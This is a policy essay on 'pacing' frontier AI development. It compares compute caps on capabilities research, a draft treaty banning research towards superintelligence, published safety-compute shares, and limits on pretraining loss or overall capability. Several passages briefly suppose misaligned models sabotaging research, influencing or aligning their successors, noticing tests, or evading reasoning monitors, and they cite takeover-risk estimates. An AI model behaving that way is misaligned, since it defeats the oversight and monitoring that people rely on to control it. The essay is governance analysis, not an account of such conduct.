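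These errors matter more as the cap gets tighter. In the example without pacing, non-capabilities R&D uses 4% of the compute. If the company had mislabelled all of it, the true capabilities share would be 70% instead of 66%, which would hardly change anyone's view of the company. With pacing, the same mistake would make the true share 31% instead of 20%. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from early disclosures based on a rough definition, but would need a much better definition before enforcing a tight cap.

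A regulator can use physical measurements to check some of a company's claims. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the electric current flowing to a chip and can reveal hidden training on chips that the company says are only running finished models. But a company could use the same kind of training to make a model refuse dangerous requests or to make it better at coding, so an auditor would still need to examine the code and data to find out what the training was for.

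A company could also keep accurate records of its own computing but pay a smaller firm to run capabilities experiments on that firm's chips, then buy the results. Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they are not using outside compute in this way, which would at least make it riskier for executives to allow it.

### Westover and Sheffield's definition

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also helps safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, and training more capable models. Elsewhere they define non-capabilities R&D as research with "minimal" effects on capabilities, a less strict standard. Almost any research might have some effect, so an auditor would have to decide how much effect to allow. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard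 to give, but say the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot use exempt compute to advance capabilities a lot.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to make the definition precise enough for a law or a voluntary commitment. They want it to meet three requirements:

1. Restricting the compute that companies spend on capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
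2. This should remain true when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
3. The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

A definition based on the researcher's aim would fail the second requirement, because a company can easily rewrite a project's stated aim. A definition based on the project's eventual effect would fail the third, because experts disagree about effects even years later, as they still do about RLHF.

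Westover and Sheffield point out that a regulator could meet all three requirements by counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the rest of their compute on improving safety and lets people outside the companies keep using the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their definition therefore exempts serving outside users, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these exemptions proved too hard to judge, they say, a regulator could drop the ones for safety and product development. Safety research would then compete with capabilities research for compute under the same cap.

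They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt work that speeds up AI, with good reason. If a regulator wrongly counts a safety project that uses 2% of a company's compute as capabilities work, the company loses room for 2% of its work. If the regulator wrongly exempts a type of research that advances capabilities, the company can move as much compute into it as it likes, so the mistake grows once companies notice it.

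Here is how four projects would probably fare under these principles:

| Project | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons | Non-capabilities | It makes the product safer without making the underlying model more capable |
| An experiment that trains models to debate hard questions in front of a weaker judge | Capabilities | The same training could make models better at work that is hard to check |
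| A study that looks for signs of deception inside a finished model | Non-capabilities | It only examines the model, though using the results to improve training could change the label |
| A new benchmark of difficult reasoning problems | Capabilities if it guides training | Developers can use the scores to choose between versions of a model |

The filter is the easiest to categorize, and Dean and Larsen give such classifiers their own line in the disclosure. The debate experiment is a form of scalable oversight, which many safety researchers consider essential. But a regulator who would rather include too much than too little would probably count it as capabilities work. The company could still run the experiment, but would have to give up an equal amount of other capabilities work.

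The benchmark shows a limit of measuring compute. Writing a set of reasoning problems takes very little compute, so labeling the benchmark as safety or capabilities work would barely change the company's total for either. Yet developers could use it for years to improve their models, and most of that benefit might go to companies other than the one that paid for it.

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. The evidence on this is mixed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each one took to develop. Among improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. If that continues, a cap will restrict more of the important work over time. But Barnett doubts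 that compute caps would be enough on their own. A cap would also give companies a new reason to look for ideas that take little compute to develop.

### Banning research by topic

Barnett also helped to write *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would restrict research itself. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make violations of the agreement harder to detect.

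They expect the restrictions to cover some machine-learning research at first, including work on better algorithms, and to expand if other approaches to AI look likely to lead to superintelligence. The ban on research that undermines detection would apply whether or not a project makes AI more capable. For instance, inspectors would rely on finding large groups of chips, so a method for training models on many small, scattered groups would be an obvious candidate for a ban, even if the resulting models were no better than today's.

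The agreement would also limit training runs, whatever their purpose:

| Compute used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is a hundred times lower than the threshold in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a similar model from scratch, even for safety research. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which is just under the limit, but it would need approval.

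A lot of AI work could still continue. People could keep using existing models, and anyone could run small training experiments on allowed topics without permission. According to the 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues, people could keep up to 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. They want the research restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and cite earlier restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as experience governments could use.

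The Hyena language model, which matched a transformer with 20% less training compute, shows why the proposal would restrict research topics as well as compute. Training a model of its size (335 million parameters) on 100 billion tokens of text takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, one-fiftieth of the level at which monitoring would begin. A compute limit would therefore not have stopped this work, but a ban on research into more efficient designs would have. The earlier study of induction heads, which helped inspire Hyena's test tasks, would probably still have been legal, because it explained how existing models worked and nobody had yet used it to design a better one.

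A ban on ideas is also harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Two people can improve an algorithm on a whiteboard without leaving any record in a data centre. Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research. This might work for a large company, where many employees would know about a project, but it might work less well for a small group of friends.

### The cost to safety research and to academics

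Any rule strict enough to prevent relabelling would also restrict some useful safety research. *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, tested its documents about well-behaved AI only on fairly small models. To test the method at the frontier, a company would have to generate the documents and pretrain a frontier model. Dean and Larsen's main examples of capabilities work include both generating data and training more capable models. The company could add the documents to a model it already planned to train, but a proper comparison needs a second model trained without them. Under a tight cap, few companies would use their compute for that second model.

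A cap would hinder mixed projects less if they had commercial value. If a company had discovered RLHF under a cap, it would have allocated computing to it because customers wanted the result. The cap would mostly displace compute-heavy safety experiments with no commercial value, which companies also have the least reason to run without outside pressure.

A regulator could reduce this loss by giving mixed work its own small allowance. The rule might allow 15% of a company's compute for ordinary capabilities work and another 5% for projects that an auditor accepts as mixed. The 5% limit would contain the damage from the auditor's mistakes, because even a company that filled it with disguised capabilities research would use only 20% of its compute on capabilities.

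Dean and Larsen's scheme would mostly not affect academics, because it applies to AI companies and measures computing power, which universities have little of. That could change if regulators tried to stop companies from moving research elsewhere. A university laboratory that accepted money or chips from a frontier company might then have to log and classify its experiments, even if it never meant to help the company get around a cap.

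The draft treaty would affect academics because it restricts research topics even when the experiments are small. A doctoral student who wanted to make models run on cheaper computers would have to find out whether the topic was legal before starting. The student might get permission, or choose a subject that was clearly legal to avoid the delay. Researchers who study efficiency for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as reducing energy use or running medical software in a hospital without a data centre, would have the same difficulty.

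### Who would decide?

In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company classifies its own work first. This is practical because its staff know the most about each project, but they also have a stake in the answer. To overrule them, the auditor needs access to code, data and research plans that the company would not want a competitor to see. AI classifiers would also do some of the sorting, and if the company built them, the auditor would have to test them for errors that favour the company.

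An auditor would gain considerable power over what companies can study. Under a tight cap, counting interpretability as capabilities work could make a company cancel a large project, while exempting it could lead companies to move in a lot of the compute they could no longer use for capabilities. Companies would lobby over these decisions, and a company might support a strict ruling on a method that only its rivals used.

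The draft treaty would give governments this power. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks, under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could change the rules quickly and would reflect which countries lead in AI. With a small council, though, researchers in member countries without a seat would have to follow restrictions that their governments had little part in writing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk is smaller than on the current path.

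Researchers and companies could challenge bad decisions more easily if the classifier published its rulings and explained them. Each ruling would also help other companies classify similar projects consistently. But to explain why a safety project counts as capabilities research, the classifier would have to describe how the project could make models more capable, which is often what the company most wants to keep from its competitors.

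## Can rules work without drawing the line?

Dean and Larsen's scheme depends on someone deciding which research counts as capabilities work. Other proposals are meant to slow AI development without requiring that decision. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that the US government could enforce through auditors with access to AI companies' internal systems. The group expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and companies to understand their own projects much better than a regulator could.

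The simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to run existing models for customers. Auditors would only need to check that each job served a customer. But safety researchers would lose access to chips too, because exempting them would require distinguishing their work from capabilities research. The group wants the pause to last only until the government can introduce a rule that lets training resume.

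Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes the same problem in international agreements. An agreement that halts all progress is easier to design than one that allows alignment research to continue and new models to be approved once they are safe enough. The second kind might require rival countries to share algorithms and other secrets. Negotiators could work out how to do this later, but they may not have long if some progress continues despite the halt.

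### Publishing instead of classifying

For the longer term, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for capabilities research. Companies would have to either publish the results and code of nearly everything they ran on the safety share or donate that compute to safety nonprofits. Auditors would mainly check that a company had published the work, not whether it was really safety research.

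This relies on companies' self-interest. A company that used its published compute to find a cheaper way to train models would pay for the whole experiment and then give the result to its competitors. It would do better to test the idea on its private 5%. The incentive is imperfect because the company would still learn the result first and might be better placed than its competitors to use it.

Honest safety research would produce some capability gains too. In its forecasts, the group assumes that these gains are worth another 5 points of capabilities compute, which doubles the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%. This is equivalent to spending a fifth of the safety compute on capabilities research. Nobody has measured this fraction. The total could also be higher because companies can read each other's work. If three equally large companies each published gains worth 5 points, with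 no overlap, each could use 15 points' worth.

Even if the publication rule failed completely, the 70% rule would still limit the damage. A company that used all its safety compute for capabilities would be putting 30% of its compute into capabilities, less than half the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example of a company without pacing. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from the requirement to serve customers, which doesn't need a definition of safety research but does need a definition of a customer. Otherwise, a company could sell access to a firm that generates training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

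Publication would also make some safety research less relevant. A company may not want to use its most advanced code in an experiment it has to publish, so its safety researchers could end up studying outdated systems. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let them ask auditors for further redactions. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities. It would raise the share if the arrangement worked.

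These redactions bring back the need to separate safety from capabilities, because auditors would have to recognise capabilities progress to make sure that companies published it. The rule also doesn't ensure that the safety research is good. A company could run thousands of slightly different versions of an old experiment and publish them all, unless an auditor had the authority to reject them as useless.

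Safety researchers would have much more compute than in Dean and Larsen's unpaced example, where all non-capabilities research gets 4%. But they would have fewer new models to study, because the company would have to train them using its small share of compute for capabilities.

### Using older models for research

As an alternative to compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, nine months is 2.5 doublings, so the newest models' horizons would be about 5.7 times as long as those of the permitted models. If the newest model could do a week's work, the permitted ones could do about a day's. The gap would shrink if the rule slowed progress.

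The rule would slow development most when AI was improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might therefore accept it, expecting it to have little effect. The rule would also delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage research or align its successor with its own goals.

Auditors would have to decide when a model is assisting with AI research, which could be unclear if an engineer asks it an ordinary coding question. The group would also like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but auditors would then have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which the rule was meant to avoid. If the exemption proved too complicated or too easy to exploit, the group would drop it. Another option is to allow AI safety research only on the compute whose results companies must publish.

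Without an exemption, the rule would disrupt the usual plan for automating safety research, in which each model helps check a successor that is only slightly more capable. The checking model would have to be at least nine months old, so it could be much less capable than the model it checks. People could still study the new model, but with weaker AI assistants.

### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer a direct limit on risk if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below a threshold, such as 1% a month.

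The 1% threshold comes from an illustration in which AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. In this illustration, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% with a risk limit. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40). If the limit stretched the transition to three years, keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly threshold of about 0.5%.

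Even a 1% risk is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The group points out that US aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk limit handles research that advances both safety and capabilities better than a rule that gives each project a single label. Assessors could credit a method like RLHF for making a company's models safer and also count the risk it adds by helping more dangerous models arrive sooner. They could let a company build a stronger model for safety research if they thought the risk was low enough. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, or to withdraw a model they caught trying to influence its successor.

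But the assessors would have to put numbers on questions like the ones about RLHF that Christiano and his critic could not settle even in hindsight. The METR risk report that the AI Futures Project cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press the assessors to be lenient, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a fixed compute share. The limit might also do little to encourage research that pays off years later, because it mainly rewards companies for keeping near-term risk low.

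### Pretraining loss as a limit

A regulator could also limit the models that research produces, whatever the research was for. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such a limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the average is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, here about 2.2, which means the model is as uncertain as if there were 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model has lower loss and perplexity.

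Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict very large amounts of data. The post disclosed OpenAI's loss figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. The figures cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

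Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to about 0.68–0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects monitors that read a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, and the milestone might be a replacement for them.

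Loss has an advantage over compute as a limit because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, according to 机器之心. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a limit on the size of training runs could miss models that a loss limit would catch.

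Companies split text into tokens differently, so their models' losses per token aren't directly comparable. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole word is just as likely, but the loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. A regulator could do so by measuring loss per character on the same texts.

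### Kaplan's response

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. The curve starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

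First, loss misses any progress from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures from Anthropic for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed much of the company's progress in that period.

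Kaplan's second concern is that companies could raise a model's loss without making it weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. A company could also train a model to reserve a tenth of its probability for a meaningless symbol. This would raise the loss by 0.105, about half the distance from GPT-4o to Pachocki's 0.7, and software could ignore the symbol when the model was in use. Auditors would probably notice such crude tricks, but they would find it harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective and claimed a legitimate reason.

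Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore slow capabilities progress while making models less safe.

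A loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if evidence from open models also holds for the leading companies. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared openly available reasoning models with similar perplexity. Their general capabilities improved about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

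Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, and that other companies and regulators could improve it over time. However, companies could use the delay to find better training methods, a point that Lorica (2026) also reports from Anthropic's response in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. This would build up the kind of software overhang that Lifland warned about. Larsen and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on pretraining algorithms, but a regulator would then have to identify that research, even when it is part of a safety project.

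### What a limit on results would do to safety research

Kaplan recommends tracking three measures besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Such a limit would also change companies' incentives without anyone having to classify their research. Suppose the limit is 150 on Anthropic's capability scale and a company could build a model that scores 154. The company could use a safety method that lowers the score by 4 points without giving up any capability it was allowed to use, and it would gain no commercial advantage from a method that raises the score by 4 points. Companies at the limit would therefore have less reason to avoid an alignment tax or to prefer safety research that also improves capabilities.

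A rule based on Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up research could still require drawing the boundary. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development covers both safety and capabilities work. If a regulator limited a figure like this, a company could reach the limit by automating only its safety research. Excluding safety research would solve this, but companies would then want to label more of their work as safety.

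Pachocki's proposal would let developers cross a limit once they have a good enough way to monitor AI, so successful safety research would directly bring stronger models closer. Companies would have a commercial reason to fund work on monitoring, but also a reason to declare monitoring solved too early. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance.

Researchers might also be unable to reach the milestone with the models they were allowed to build. Pachocki expects models near the 0.7 threshold to be more aware of being tested, and a new monitoring method might work on weaker models but fail on these stronger ones. Developers could allow one stronger model for safety tests only, but someone would have to make sure the company did not also use it to improve its products or next model.

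### Slowing down only if necessary

IFP suggested in August 2026 that pacing should begin only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. The government would specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building applications like AlphaFold, making models safer, or preparing society for attacks that use AI.

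IFP does not specify the thresholds, but wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to draft guidelines that cover them. The guidelines would also cover how companies should divide resources between capabilities research and safety techniques, and which kinds of capabilities research pose less risk. Writing them would require many of the same judgements as Dean and Larsen's scheme.

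But not every decision would depend on those judgements. A company that stopped a dangerous project and used the compute to serve customers would comply without having to prove that anything was safety research. Many companies would probably choose this because it makes money, so safety research might gain little unless the government offered a larger reward for it. That reward would give companies a reason to relabel their work as safety research.

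IFP's version would interfere least with safety research that needs stronger models, because development would continue as usual below the thresholds. Even a paced version of automated research might improve AI much faster than it improves today. Safety researchers would then keep getting stronger models but might not have enough time to study them.

### The politics of pacing

The company leaders who support pacing don't agree on a rule. Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Kaplan replied within two weeks that a single measure was not enough. The companies' interests also conflict, because the choice of measure can determine which one reaches a limit first.

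A loss limit could easily become the kind of flawed rule that Leicht feared policymakers would adopt, because it can be stated in one sentence and doesn't restrict reinforcement learning. Its supporters hope to add other limits later, but that might be difficult if political interest has faded by then.

IFP worries about the opposite problem: a serious incident could create so much public pressure that politicians act hastily. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow capabilities research but also reduce the compute available for everything else, including safety. It argues that policies adopted now should target serious and irreversible harms and have few downsides if the feared risks never appear. They should also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone is likely to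 misuse.

### The case against slowing down

One argument against any slowdown is that it would delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. The danger might also be exaggerated. IFP acknowledges that even fully automated research might only maintain the current rate of progress, and noted in August that Epoch AI's tests had not shown a recent acceleration. The evidence has since become less reassuring, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster over the past year.

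A common objection to the United States slowing down alone is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped, because Chinese companies rely on American models and algorithms. A rule requiring companies to publish their safety research could shorten that time, since Chinese developers could use any capability gains in that research.

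Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to slow down but thinks using it could do harm. International controls could concentrate power in a few institutions or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Badly designed controls could cause a political backlash without making AI safer. Any chips outside an agreement would become more useful as research on algorithms continued.

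Even so, Carlsmith argues that people who reject every form of restraint have no plan for a situation in which humanity could survive only with more time. This is a good reply to someone who opposes even having the option to slow down. It is less convincing against someone who accepts the danger but expects a particular rule to fail or a government to abuse it.

The AI Futures Project recommends trying a published safety share of 5–20% now. A trial at 5% would cost companies relatively little and would not require anyone to support a wider slowdown. It would also provide evidence on how much published safety research contributes to capabilities, which the group currently has to assume in its forecasts.
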